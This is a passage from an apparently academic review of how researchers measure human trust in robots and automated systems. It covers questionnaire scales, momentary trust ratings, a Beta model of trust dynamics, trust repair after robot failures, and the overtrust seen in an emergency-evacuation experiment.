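Here $x_i$ is a person's answer to item $i$, $f$ is their level on the factor, $\lambda_i$ is the item's loading (how strongly the answer depends on the factor), and $\varepsilon_i$ is everything else that affects the answer. In standardised units, the correlation between two items that share only this factor should equal the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 imply a correlation of 0.56. Exploratory factor analysis infers the factors from the correlations, and the developers drop items that load weakly or on several factors at once. Since this procedure will find some pattern in almost any data, they should then use confirmatory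 factor analysis, in which they specify the structure in advance and test how well it fits new people's answers.

Developers also report internal consistency, usually as Cronbach's alpha. For $k$ items with an average correlation of $\bar r$, its standardised form is

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar r}$$

Nine items with an average correlation of 0.57 give a Cronbach's alpha of about 0.92, well above the usual minimum of 0.7. But alpha also rises with the number of items, so forty items with an average correlation of only 0.3 would reach 0.94. A high alpha means that the items have something in common, which may or may not be trust.

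The most informative test of a trust questionnaire is whether its scores change when people's trust should change. If one group works with a robot that succeeds 90% of the time, another works with a robot that succeeds half the time, and both groups get the same score, the questionnaire is probably measuring something other than trust in the robot.

### The Jian scale

Jian, Bisantz and colleagues proposed the best-known trust scale, which has 12 items, in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998), a report for the US Air Force. A journal version followed in 2000. Earlier questionnaires had taken their items from theories of trust, but Jian and colleagues wanted to start from what people mean by the word "trust".

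Seven graduate students of linguistics or English first sorted words by whether they had to do with trust. Next, 120 people rated 96 words for how closely each was related to trust or distrust, thinking of automated systems, other people or trust in general. Finally, 30 people compared 30 of the words, rating the similarity of all 435 pairs. A cluster analysis grouped the words that people had rated as similar, and each group was the basis for a statement. For example, the group that included "lie", "betray" and "phony" led to the statement that the system is deceptive.

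Words that scored high for trust scored low for distrust, with correlations of about −0.95, so Jian and colleagues treated the two as opposite ends of one dimension. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look because they are across words rather than people. They show that "honesty" counts towards trust about as much as it counts against distrust, but not that a person who is confident in a robot has no suspicions about it. A hospital porter may be sure that a delivery robot will find the right ward and still suspect it of recording conversations. Some later researchers therefore score the trust and distrust items separately.

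None of the three studies asked anyone to rate an actual machine. Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database (2025), a website with expert reviews of scales for human-robot interaction, also object that participants rated words while the final scale consists of statements, and that it is unclear whether anyone tested the statements. They add that the items seem to be based on the clusters for trust between people. The 1998 report supports this. "Sneaky" and "steal" are grouped together in the results for people, and this pair became the statement that the system behaves in an underhanded way. In the results for automated systems, "sneaky" is next to "misleading" and "steal" is next to "cheat". Using the clusters for people may have made little difference, since the order of the words in the two analyses correlated at 0.89.

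In *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found that the survey itself skews people's answers towards positive ratings. They also found at least 100 reports that had used it unaltered.

One likely reason is the wording. Five of the 12 items are accusations, such as deceit, which most users of a delivery robot will reject even if it delivers badly, and each rejection counts as trust. Suppose someone gives the lowest answer, 1, to all five accusations and a neutral 4 to the seven favourable items. After reversing the answers to the accusations, so that each 1 becomes a 7, the researcher calculates a score of (5 × 7 + 7 × 4) / 12 = 5.25 on a seven-point scale, although this person has said nothing good about the robot. The order could also matter, because the accusations come first. They might put people on their guard, or rejecting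 them might make people feel committed to a good opinion.

A skewed scale can still be useful for comparisons. If it adds 0.8 points to everyone's score, the difference between a group with a display and a group without one stays the same, unless scores are too high to rise that much. The bias does more harm when someone reads a score of 5.25 as a sign that people trust the robot a lot. Rewriting the items to correct the bias also carries a risk. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) points out that altering the components of a validated survey can easily invalidate it.

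A more serious doubt is whether the Jian scale measures trust in a particular machine at all. Its developers asked about automation in the abstract, so it may partly capture a person's general readiness to trust machines. When Schaefer varied reliability in an experiment, trust ratings on other instruments changed but scores on the Jian scale did not. A trust scale most needs to detect this kind of change. However, Schaefer developed a rival scale for robots, and a small experiment can easily miss a real effect.

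### Three alternatives

Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale-HRI has 40 items, based on people's descriptions of robots and what robots do. Respondents estimate what percentage of the time the robot will, for instance, malfunction or follow directions. Factor analysis produced four components, roughly capability, behaviour, task and appearance. Scores changed with the robot's reliability, but the validation involved only 21 participants, compared with 580 responses used to develop the items.

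The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT), by the psychologists Ullman and Malle, has people rate how well each adjective in a list describes the robot. It separates performance trust, which covers reliability and competence, from moral trust, which in the 20-item version covers ethics, transparency and benevolence.

Merritt's scale is much shorter, with six items. She wrote it for an experiment in which people searched X-ray images of luggage with help from an automated weapon detector. Respondents report directly whether they trust the system, can depend on it and have confidence in its advice.

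| Scale | Items | How people answer | What it takes trust to be | A typical item, paraphrased |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jian | 12 | From "not at all" to "extremely", 7 points | One dimension from distrust to trust | I am wary of this system |
| Schaefer | 40 | Percentage of the time, from 0 to 100 | Expectations about what the robot does and is like | How often will it make errors? |
| MDMT | 20 | From "not at all" to "very", 8 points, or "does not fit" | Performance trust and moral trust | How skilled is it? How sincere? |
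| Merritt | 6 | Degree of agreement | An overall attitude to one system | I can depend on it |

Schaefer's response format is better for measuring calibration than a seven-point scale, because researchers can check a user's prediction that the robot will malfunction 20% of the time but not a rating of 5 out of 7 for dependability. The total score loses much of this advantage because it averages such predictions with items on whether the robot is friendly or lifelike. Merritt's items avoid that problem and take less than a minute to answer, but researchers can't use them to find out why trust is low.

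### Asking whether a machine is kind

Several of these items make sense only for a moral agent. "Benevolent" and "has integrity" are the clearest cases, but even Merritt's scale includes an item on whether people can rely on the system to do its best. Someone who gives a warehouse robot the lowest rating for kindness may mean that it is unkind, or that kindness doesn't apply to it. Both meanings produce the same rating, and averaging it into a total makes the robot seem less trusted than it is. On the Jian scale, this ambiguity raises the score instead, because most of the moral items describe faults and a low rating on them counts as trust.

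The MDMT's "does not fit" option addresses part of this problem. But the people who choose it most often may see robots differently from other respondents, and their scores are based on the fewest items.

There is still a reasonable case for including moral items, because people do attribute motives to machines, and this may affect how they behave. If a companion robot quietly reports to a patient's family, it is sensible to ask whether the robot is sincere, although the answer is really about the people who designed and installed it. But the performance items are the ones to use for comparing trust with ability.

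### A scale for perceived transparency

Researchers who vary a robot's transparency also need to know whether people noticed. To measure this, Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues developed the Transparency Of RObots Scale (TOROS) in three stages with 1,223 participants (*Measuring transparency in intelligent robots*, 2025).

The first stage produced 64 questionnaire items, 16 each on legibility, explainability, predictability and "meta-understanding" (having a mental model of how the robot works). People rate their agreement with each item on a seven-point scale.

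In the second stage, 322 people each saw one of eight illustrated scenes of a robot on its way to a charging station. The scenes combined high or low legibility, explainability and predictability in every possible way. After exploratory factor analysis and the removal of near-duplicates, 26 items remained, in three factors:

- Illegibility has ten items, such as finding the robot's overall functioning a mystery. It absorbed the surviving items on meta-understanding, apart from one.
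- Explainability has seven, such as finding its explanations clear.
- Predictability has nine, such as finding its next moves easy to foresee.

The third stage tested this structure on 901 new people, who watched a video of Pepper, a humanoid robot, behaving with either high or low transparency. They answered in English, German or Italian. The three factors fitted the data acceptably in English and Italian but less well in German. On one common fit index, where values above 0.90 are acceptable, the English version scored 0.930, the Italian 0.943 and the German 0.890. Alpha was at least 0.92 for every factor in every language.

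A journal reviewer suspected that illegibility was an artefact of wording, since eight of its ten items are negative and people tend to answer negative items alike. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore tested a model that only separated positive from negative items. It fitted poorly in all three languages, which largely answers the objection. Differences between countries' averages are still hard to interpret, because the same answer may not indicate the same level of perceived transparency in different languages.

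TOROS scores change with a robot's transparency, as they should. Perceived transparency was about two points higher after the high-transparency video (d = 1.99). The subscales are less precise. In the second stage, adding explanations accounted for about 13% of the variance in illegibility scores that other factors left unexplained, while making the robot more legible accounted for only 3%. Explanations also affected predictability scores more than the robot's predictability did (12% against 7%). People seem to form a general impression of how clear a robot is, which a good explanation improves, so designers can't conclude from higher predictability scores that the robot's movements have become easier to predict.

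The high-transparency video also raised performance trust (d = 0.73), moral trust (d = 0.38) and acceptance of the robot (d = 0.44), and slightly reduced anxiety. Angelopoulos and colleagues expected transparency to increase trust and acceptance, so they take these results as support for the scale's validity. Another reviewer asked whether a scale that correlates so strongly with trust is needed. Angelopoulos and colleagues answered that transparency and trust are distinct, and that the videos affected TOROS scores far more than trust scores, as expected if TOROS measures transparency more directly.

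That answers the reviewer well, but it doesn't address calibration. Angelopoulos and colleagues varied the robot's transparency but not its ability, and the participants only watched, so we can't tell whether the extra trust in Pepper was deserved.

TOROS also does not test whether people understand the robot. The experiments with R5 showed that people judge their own understanding poorly, so they could rate a fluent but false explanation as highly clear and useful.

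### When transparency is part of the trust score

Angelopoulos and colleagues measured trust with the 20-item MDMT, which further complicates the trust results. Four of the MDMT's twelve moral items (transparent, genuine, sincere and candid) form a transparency subscale. If people rate a more transparent robot as more transparent, its moral trust score rises by definition.

The overlap is large enough that the whole effect on moral trust could come from people noticing the manipulation, although the averages don't show whether it did. Moral trust rose by about 0.56 points. If the other eight moral items had not changed, the four transparency items would have needed to rise by about 1.7 points to produce this, and TOROS scores rose by two. The Italian answers are another reason for caution, because moral trust correlated with perceived transparency at only 0.05 in that sample, compared with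 0.37 in the English sample and 0.46 in the German one.

Only one of the eight performance trust items, "predictable", clearly overlaps with TOROS. To produce the observed increase of about 0.9 on its own, that item would have had to rise by more than the scale's full seven points, so people evidently also rated the transparent robot as more reliable or more competent. This finding is sounder as a measurement, but it is more worrying for calibration because participants rated the robot's performance higher after a change in how it communicated.

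Like the MDMT, Körber's 19-item scale mixes trust with transparency. It includes a statement that the system's state was always clear, which the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) reproduces with the rest of the scale. The argument for such items is that openness is one of the ordinary reasons for trusting someone, so a full account of trust should include it. That is fine for a survey of attitudes to robots. But in an experiment on whether transparency increases trust, these items make the cause part of the measure of the effect, so researchers should at least report them separately.

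### What a high score can show

Most of these questionnaires produce a single score after the task is over. That score cannot measure resolution, which is how closely a user's trust follows changes in the robot's ability. A user who knows that the robot does worse in poor light and a user who knows only its average success rate should give the same answer when asked afterwards how often it succeeds. The researcher could ask about good and poor light separately, or repeat a short rating during the task, although this would interrupt it. A single score is adequate when the robot's ability stays constant and the researcher only wants to know whether one group trusts it more than another.

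Suppose an experimenter randomly assigns people to use a robot with or without a display, and their average trust is 5.8 with the display and 5.0 without it. If the scale is sound, the display raised trust, and the experimenter may reasonably expect people to rely on the robot somewhat more. But if nobody measured the robot's ability, the scores cannot show whether the extra trust was warranted.

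Even if the experimenter measured the robot's ability afterwards and found that it succeeded 80% of the time, they couldn't say whether a rating of 5.8 was too high, because no point on a seven-point agreement scale corresponds to an 80% success rate. To judge calibration, the experimenter also needs either answers in the same units as the robot's performance or a comparison between situations in which the robot's ability differs.

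## Momentary ratings, and how trust changes as the robot succeeds and fails

Researchers track how trust changes during a task by asking people to rate their trust repeatedly while they work with the robot. These momentary ratings are short, often a single item, so they capture less detail than a long scale, but researchers can plot them over time alongside the robot's successes and failures.

### Sliders, ratings after each trial and button presses

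Lee and Moray plotted an early curve of trust over time in a 1992 experiment, which Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) describe in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant for 60 trials over three days and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. A pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slowly while the pump was reliable and fell steeply after each fault.

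Yang and colleagues used a slider in their own experiment. They showed 75 adults 150 pictures, then 40 pairs in which only one picture was familiar. For each pair, participants picked a picture, saw which one an automated aid recommended, picked again, and learned whether their final answer was right. They then moved a slider between no trust in the aid and complete trust, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100. Participants in the laboratory averaged just under nine minutes for all 40 trials, or about 13 seconds each, so a slider adds little time when a task is already divided into short trials.

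People can also rate their trust repeatedly during longer tasks. In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (2022), participants searched 100 houses with recommendations from a drone and rated their trust after each house. The task took 51.5 minutes on average.

In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024), participants commanded a robot arm that sorted stowage on a simulated International Space Station, and could rate their trust at any time by moving a slider beside the video. One version of the robot put everything in the right place, and another misplaced half the items. When people changed their rating, they raised it by an average of 16.3 points out of 100 with the good version and lowered it by 14.7 with the bad one. But each trial consisted of four grasps, and most of the ratings came during the last, perhaps because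 people wanted to see more before they judged. So a slider that people can move at any time may yield roughly one rating per trial. When a rating stays the same, the person's trust may not have changed, or they may have been too busy to update it.

An operator who is steering a robot can't easily pause to rate their trust on a slider. Munjal Desai and Holly Yanco's robotics group therefore asked operators every 25 seconds only whether their trust had increased, decreased or stayed the same. Operators can answer this with one button press, but a slight doubt and a total loss of confidence both count as a decrease.

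### What the area under the curve keeps and loses

To compare whole runs, researchers often reduce the curve to the area under it. In the simplest version, every operator starts at 0, each "increased" adds 1, each "decreased" subtracts 1, and the area is the sum of the levels after all the prompts. Consider three operators who each answer 12 prompts:

| Operator | Answers | Level at the end | Area |
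| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | "Same" throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | "Decreased" at prompts 2 and 3, "increased" at 5 and 6, otherwise "same" | 0 | −6 |
| Cara | "Decreased" at prompt 7, otherwise "same" | −1 | −6 |

Ben lost confidence for a while, but a rating at the end of the run would not distinguish him from Ann. The area under the curve does, but it is the same for Ben, who lost much of his trust and then regained it, and Cara, who lost a little and did not regain it. Because the area doesn't preserve the shape of the curve, it can't show whether trust fell when the robot was actually failing.

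The area also gives early losses more weight. An operator who presses "decreased" once and never recovers scores −11 if that happens at prompt 2 but −2 if it happens at prompt 11, even though the loss of trust is the same size. Because every operator starts at 0, the area also cannot show that one trusted the robot far more than another at the start.

### Interruption, and whether asking changes the answer

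Every trust prompt takes some attention from the task, and Desai's group designed their experiment with this in mind. In earlier runs, operators had to acknowledge high readings from simulated carbon dioxide and temperature sensors. The trust prompts replaced those readings, which kept operators about as busy as before. Adding prompts to an already full task could change how much people rely on the robot by raising their workload.

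Asking for ratings could also change trust itself. Someone asked to rate the robot just after seeing it fail may decide that the rating ought to change, even if they would otherwise have thought nothing of the mistake. Someone who remembers their last rating may instead repeat it to seem consistent, which would make the ratings vary less. It is hard to guess which tendency is stronger. An experimenter could find out by prompting a random half of the participants during the task, asking everyone at the end, and comparing the two groups' final ratings and reliance. Yang and colleagues had every participant rate the aid after every trial, so their data don't allow this comparison.

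### When the robot fails matters

*Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues, 2013) used momentary ratings to study the timing of failures. An earlier experiment, *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012), had found that drops in a robot's reliability affect trust and how often people switch between control modes.

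Yanco, Desai and two colleagues describe the method in a chapter of *Robust Intelligence and Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Mittu, Sofge and colleagues, 2016). Operators drove a wheeled robot by remote control along a corridor with five boxes. The robot was about 0.7 metres wide, and the gap beside each box was only 0.9 metres. Labels on the boxes told operators which side to pass on, or to turn round. The robot followed a programmed path, so that the researchers could decide exactly when it would go wrong, but operators believed it was reading the same directions from barcodes.

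Operators could switch between two modes as often as they liked. In the fully autonomous mode, the robot ignored their steering. In the robot-assisted mode, it suggested a direction, which they could easily override. Both modes had the same top speed, about 0.12 metres per second, so operators had no reason to choose one for speed. They could earn up to 30 dollars, 20 of which depended on their performance and time. In either mode, they lost 20 points out of 100 for each box they passed on the wrong side.

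After two practice runs, each participant drove five runs of about 61 metres. The robot was reliable throughout the first run. The order of the other four varied. In one, reliability stayed high, and in the other three it dropped early, in the middle or late. Each drop lasted for about a third of the course, and every run began with the robot working well. A run takes about eight and a half minutes at top speed, so a prompt every 25 seconds yields at least 20 answers per run.

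The momentary ratings showed that early drops in reliability reduced trust, but the questionnaire after the run masked this loss. Desai and colleagues connect this to the primacy-recency effect, the tendency to remember the beginning and end of an experience best. They also report that trust showed inertia, meaning it was slow to follow changes in the robot's reliability. An operator with a lot of inertia keeps trusting the robot for a while after it begins to fail, and keeps doubting it after it recovers.

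Comparisons between early and late drops call for caution. Trust has inertia, and the area under the curve counts an unrecovered early loss many more times than a late one, so early drops would produce smaller areas even if every drop hurt trust equally. The masking result is safer because it depends only on a loss during the run that the final questionnaire does not detect.

### Feedback that changed reliance but not trust

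Desai and colleagues also tested a form of transparency by showing some operators an indicator of the robot's confidence in its own sensors and decisions. These operators hit fewer objects, made fewer wrong turns and finished sooner than operators without the indicator. They also switched modes more often and were better at choosing when to use each, but their workload was higher. Their trust did not differ from the other operators'.

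So a display can improve reliance without changing the trust score. The 2013 paper's claim that feedback altered how operators divided control "independent of trust" may be too strong. Like the honest display that identified good and poor rovers, the indicator may have raised trust while the robot was working and lowered it before a mistake, which would leave the average, and therefore the area under the curve, unchanged. Ruling this out would require comparing trust separately for good and bad stretches. In either case, an experimenter who had measured only overall trust would have concluded that the feedback had no effect.

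The groups were small and differed in age. Yanco's slides, *Designing Robots for Humans*, list 12 people with an average age of 37 in the experiment without feedback and 16 with an average age of 22 in the experiment with feedback. Younger people may be quicker with a gamepad, which could explain some of the better driving. The chapter and the slides report no gain in trust, but a project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, says that status feedback "can improve trust". The chapter deserves more weight because it describes the comparison in more detail.

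Yanco recommends giving feedback only when the robot is failing, which would spare the operator's attention the rest of the time. That works if the robot can detect its own failures. If it can't, the operator will take the lack of feedback to mean that the robot is working properly.

In another experiment in the series, by contrast, the researchers altered the interface so that operators were less aware of what was happening around the robot. These operators trusted the robot more and used the autonomous mode more, although they rated its performance lower. Yanco and her colleagues had not expected trust to rise. They suggest that it rose because operators relied more on the robot when the task became difficult to do by hand. If so, relying on the robot led operators to trust it, and the usual assumption that people rely on a robot because they trust it does not always hold.

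### Why failures count for more than successes

In the picture experiment, Yang and colleagues found that a wrong recommendation from the aid changed trust more than a correct one did. This negativity bias had appeared in earlier studies with only one or two failures. It still held here, where failures were fairly common because the aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time.

The size of each change in trust also depended on factors other than the aid's performance. Trust fell more after a wrong recommendation when the participant's final answer was also wrong. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, and illustrate it with a clinical system that wrongly tells two patients they don't need a colonoscopy. One has the examination anyway and survives, while the other develops cancer. The system made the same mistake in both cases, but people would probably judge it more harshly in the second.

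There was also a contrast effect, with a correct recommendation raising trust more when the participant's own first answer had been wrong. A wrong recommendation seemed to lower trust somewhat more when the participant's first answer had been right, though this difference was only marginal. If the rating is meant to judge the aid's ability, letting one's own answer affect it is a mistake, because whether a participant remembers a picture has no bearing on how good the algorithm is. But a participant who keeps finding that the aid is right where they are wrong has learned something useful about whether to rely on it. The rating may combine a judgement of the aid's ability with a judgement of whether to rely on it.

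### A model of trust after each success and failure

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, turned these regularities into a model. They treat a person's trust after the robot's $i$-th task as a random quantity with a Beta distribution, a family of probability distributions over the numbers from 0 to 1. Two parameters fix its shape, and one can think of $\alpha_i$ as the weight of the person's good experience and $\beta_i$ as the weight of the bad. The expected trust is

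$$\hat t_i = \frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_i + \beta_i}$$

A success adds a weight $w^s$ to $\alpha$ only, and a failure adds a weight $w^f$ to $\beta$ only. Each person has their own starting values and weights.

Take a nurse who has worked with a delivery robot for a few days, with $\alpha = 8$ and $\beta = 2$, so that her trust is 8/10 = 0.80. Let a success have a weight of 1 and a failure a weight of 3. After a success her trust is 9/11, or 0.82. After a failure it is 8/13, or 0.62. A colleague with the same weights but ten times the experience reacts far less:

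| | Trust before | After a success | After a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nurse with $\alpha = 8$, $\beta = 2$ | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Colleague with $\alpha = 80$, $\beta = 20$ | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The model reproduces three properties of trust seen in earlier experiments. Trust has continuity, since each value builds on the last. It has negativity bias if $w^f$ is larger than $w^s$. It also stabilises, because each new outcome changes the ratio less as experience accumulates.

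The failure lowers the nurse's trust by about ten times as much as the success raises it. The weights explain only part of this difference. If a failure also had a weight of 1, it would lower her trust to 8/11, or 0.73, which is still four times as large a change as a success makes. This is because someone who expects the robot to succeed learns much more from a failure than from a success. When trust is high, a sharper response to failures than to successes is therefore a bias only if failures count for more than they should, as they do when $w^f$ exceeds $w^s$.

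That extra weight matters in the long run. If the robot succeeds in a fraction $r$ of its tasks, the model's expected trust settles at

$$\frac{r\,w^s}{r\,w^s + (1-r)\,w^f}$$

With equal weights this equals $r$, so a person who uses a robot with an 80% success rate ends up at 0.80. With weights of 1 and 3, they end up at 0.57. If trust on this scale stands for the expected chance of success, their trust has stabilised well below the robot's ability, and more experience will not correct it.

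Stable trust is an advantage only as long as the robot itself stays the same, because it adjusts slowly when the robot changes. Suppose that dirt blocks the robot's sensors and it begins to fail at every delivery. The nurse's trust falls below 0.70 after one failure, but her experienced colleague's trust falls that far only after five.

The model also ignores the order of events, since only the total weights of successes and failures enter the ratio. Final trust is the same whether a bad patch comes early or late in a run. That fits poorly with the primacy-recency effect that concerned Desai and colleagues, in which the most recent events influence the overall judgement.

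*Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (2021) reports that Guo and Yang tested the model's predictions of people's trust ratings on data from 39 people who worked with four drones in a simulated surveillance mission. The root mean square error was 0.072, a typical error of about 7 points on a 100-point slider. To make predictions for a new person, the model starts from the parameters of people who have already worked with the same robot, then adjusts them to fit the new person's ratings. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) fits the model to each participant in this way and reports that Beta models have outperformed others.

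An error of 7 points is small, but trust usually changes slowly, so predicting that the next rating will equal the last should also do quite well. Even if a model predicted every rating correctly, we might still not know whether the person will take the robot's advice, or whether they should. Roboticists are interested in such models mainly because a robot that can predict its user's trust could adapt its behaviour.

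### What moves trust besides ability

Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011) pooled the results of many studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*. They concluded that the robot's characteristics, above all its performance, contributed most to trust, and that the environment had a moderate influence.

Schaefer and colleagues (2016), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation*, extended the analysis to automation in general. In studies that compared groups, automation-related factors shifted trust by an average of 0.53 standard deviations, and personal factors by 0.49. The gap was much wider in studies that reported correlations, at 0.41 for automation-related factors and 0.16 for personal ones. There were too few results on environmental factors to calculate an effect. Performance clearly matters, but these figures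 suggest that other influences could also matter a great deal. The regression in Desai's 2012 experiment linked trust more closely to the operators' own actions than to the robot's performance.

Many designers hope that an expressive, friendly manner will protect a robot's reputation when it makes mistakes. A 2026 study in *Science Robotics* tested this, and its researchers summarised it for a general audience (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, 2026). Fifty people talked and made joint decisions with Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot that sometimes gave sound advice and sometimes interrupted them or pushed illogical suggestions. Pepper gestured, nodded and made eye contact with some participants and stayed motionless with others. The researchers measured how far participants trusted the robot, how much it influenced their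 decisions, their levels of the hormone oxytocin and, with a sensor on the forehead, activity in the front of the brain.

Pepper's errors lowered both trust and influence, whether or not the robot was expressive. Expressiveness did change the hormonal response. Oxytocin rose when the animated robot made errors, and the people with the highest levels trusted it least and took its advice least often. Ayaz and colleagues interpret this to mean that people treat an expressive robot's mistake as a social offence and a motionless robot's mistake as a malfunction. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because they did not manipulate oxytocin. The robot's errors also combined bad manners with bad advice, and only bad advice bears directly on whether to rely on it. All the participants were young men, as the team acknowledges in a shorter account for DT Next, and the study used a single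 model of robot.

Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, got a less reassuring result with a robot dog. Eighty students took turns with the dog searching an outdoor area for cubes that carried the key to a coded message. A competent dog found cubes with the symbols they needed, while an incompetent one led them to useless cubes or missed good ones. The researchers varied the dog's attentiveness independently of its competence. An attentive dog followed students during their turns, did a "happy dance" when they found a relevant cube and hung its head when they didn't, while an inattentive one kept its distance and did not react. A hidden researcher controlled the robot throughout.

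The students reported their cognitive trust, meaning their belief that the robot was reliable and accurate. When the dog was inattentive, students who had worked with an incompetent dog trusted it much less than those who had worked with a competent one. When it was attentive, the two groups reported about the same trust. Following someone around does not make a robot better at finding cubes, so calibrated trust would still have been lower for the incompetent dog.

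"About as much" does not rule out a moderate difference, which an experiment with 80 people spread over four conditions could have missed. The stakes were also low, as a useless cube wasted only a little time. And the results are self-reports, so the students may have been more careful when deciding where to search than when filling in the form. Still, the dog's attentiveness apparently protected people's opinion of it, whereas Pepper's gestures did not. One possible reason is that Pepper was rude to people when it erred, while the dog only failed at its own job and stayed friendly, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

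### Repairing trust after a failure

The simplest way for a robot to regain trust is to perform well. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, 2026) reports that successes restored people's view of a robot's reliability after a failure. A success had the same effect whether or not it came straight after a failure. The Beta model predicts almost the same thing, because a success raises the nurse's trust by 0.02 before the failure and 0.03 after it. But her trust would take 12 successes in a row to climb from 0.62 back to 0.80, and a robot that succeeds 80% of the time has only about a 7% chance of achieving that.

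Researchers have therefore looked for quicker remedies. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics and Trust Repair* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 people did two tasks modelled on construction work with a four-legged robot, which fetched bricks in one and counted them in the other. After a failure, the robot displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. People had lost a good deal of trust, and after the apology they regained 44% of the loss in the delivery task and 38% in the counting task. A person whose trust had fallen from 80 to 50 would return to about 63 at the 44% rate.

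Ratings recovered mostly on items about interaction and communication, while ratings of the robot's competence recovered only in part. This was sensible, since an apology does not improve a robot's ability to count bricks. It would be reasonable to raise one's estimate of the robot's competence if the apology came with evidence of a repair, or with an explanation showing that the failure was a rare accident. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016), in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, studied apologies, promises to do better and additional reasons to trust the robot, all in a simulated office evacuation. A reason can carry information about the robot's ability, but an unreliable robot can apologize or make a promise as easily as a reliable one.

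Trust repair also seems to have limits. Lionel Robert and Connor Esterwood found that people's trust did not fully recover after a robot had failed and tried to make amends three times, as the World Economic Forum (2023) reports. Esterwood regrets that a robot that has learned from its mistakes may get no chance to prove it. That is a loss if the robot has improved, but people are right not to restore their trust in a robot that has failed three times for the same reason.

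### Following a robot that has performed badly

These experiments suggest that people who have seen a robot fail will be slower to follow it. In *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette and Wagner, 2015), a single failure by a robot guide likewise caused a significant loss of trust in the next round. A later physical experiment gave a very different result.

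In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot led each participant to a meeting room in an office building. It took half of them there directly, but with the other half it first entered the wrong room and went round in circles. While the participant worked in the meeting room with the door shut, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. Participants who opened the door saw the robot, now brightly lit, pointing towards an exit at the back of the building that they had not used before. They could instead have left by the marked door they had come in through.

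All 26 participants followed the robot, including the 13 who had watched it get lost a few minutes earlier. The sample is small, but a result this lopsided is unlikely to be an accident of sampling. Even if one in five people who had seen the robot get lost were inclined to refuse, the chance of all 13 following it would be only about 5%.

The researchers then made the robot's faults more obvious in small follow-up studies. In some, an experimenter told participants that the robot had broken down, but most still followed it when the alarm went off. In the most extreme version, the robot pointed six people towards a dark room with furniture blocking the doorway. Two tried to go in, two stayed beside the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left the way they had come.

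Robinette and his colleagues suggest that the robot became an authority figure in the emergency. It carried a sign that identified it as an emergency guide, and people under time pressure may defer to anything that seems to have been put there to help. Participants may also have thought that a robot that took a bad route to a meeting room could still lead them to an exit. Ability at one task is often a poor guide to ability at another, for robots as well as people, so the bad-experience group had some reason to set aside what they had seen. That reason is weaker for the participants whom an experimenter had told that the robot was broken.

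A more basic objection is that the participants may have followed the robot because it belonged to the experimenters, whom they trusted. They knew they were taking part in a university study, and could reasonably assume that the researchers would not let a robot lead them into danger and that someone had meant it to point where it did. Some may also have guessed that the fire was part of the experiment and followed the robot to play along. The two people who waited beside the robot until someone came for them fit this explanation well.

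The objection weakens the conclusion that people trust robots too much, but it weakens the warning for designers less. People in a real building may also assume that a competent owner installed the emergency robot and that somebody has tested it. They would then follow it because they trust the owner, and its earlier mistakes might again make little difference. To separate the two kinds of trust, an experimenter could replace the robot with a plain cardboard arrow. If just as many people followed the arrow, trust in the robot itself would explain little of why people followed it. The experimenter could also ask participants to rate the robot shortly before the alarm. If they rated it low but still followed it, that would mean they had learned from its mistakes but did not act on what they had learned.

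## Scoring whether trust and reliance match the robot's ability

To say that people in the evacuation experiment trusted the robot too much, a researcher would need to measure both how much they trusted it and how often it could have led them to safety. The two measurements must be in the same units.

### Putting trust and ability on one scale

Suppose a robot succeeds at 80% of its tasks and a user rates their trust in it at 5 out of 7. The rating can be converted to a percentage in different ways, and the choice between them is arbitrary. Dividing 5 by 7 gives 71%, so the user would seem to undertrust the robot by 9 percentage points. Treating the lowest rating, 1, as 0% and the highest, 7, as 100% gives 67%, which makes the gap 13 points. The user may also think that the robot almost always succeeds but have given it a lower rating because it is slow.

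*How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines how people without training in robotics interpret the test results of general-purpose robot arms. In the online study, 101 people judged 16 household tasks, such as moving an eggplant from a sink to a pot. They rated their confidence in the robot on a five-point scale before watching a video of one attempt. When people gave the highest rating, the robot's estimated success rate for the task averaged only about 76%. Sheidlower and colleagues see this as a possible sign of miscalibration. But people may "strongly agree" that they are confident in a robot that succeeds three times out of four, so the rating alone doesn't establish whether they were miscalibrated.

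The researchers also counted "agree" and "strongly agree" as predictions of success, and every other answer as a prediction of failure. By this count, people who saw the robot's estimated success rate predicted 61.9% of outcomes correctly. The robots' average success rate was about 66%, so someone who always predicted success would have done slightly better. This doesn't necessarily mean that people ignored the estimates, because the method counts every "neutral" answer as a prediction of failure.

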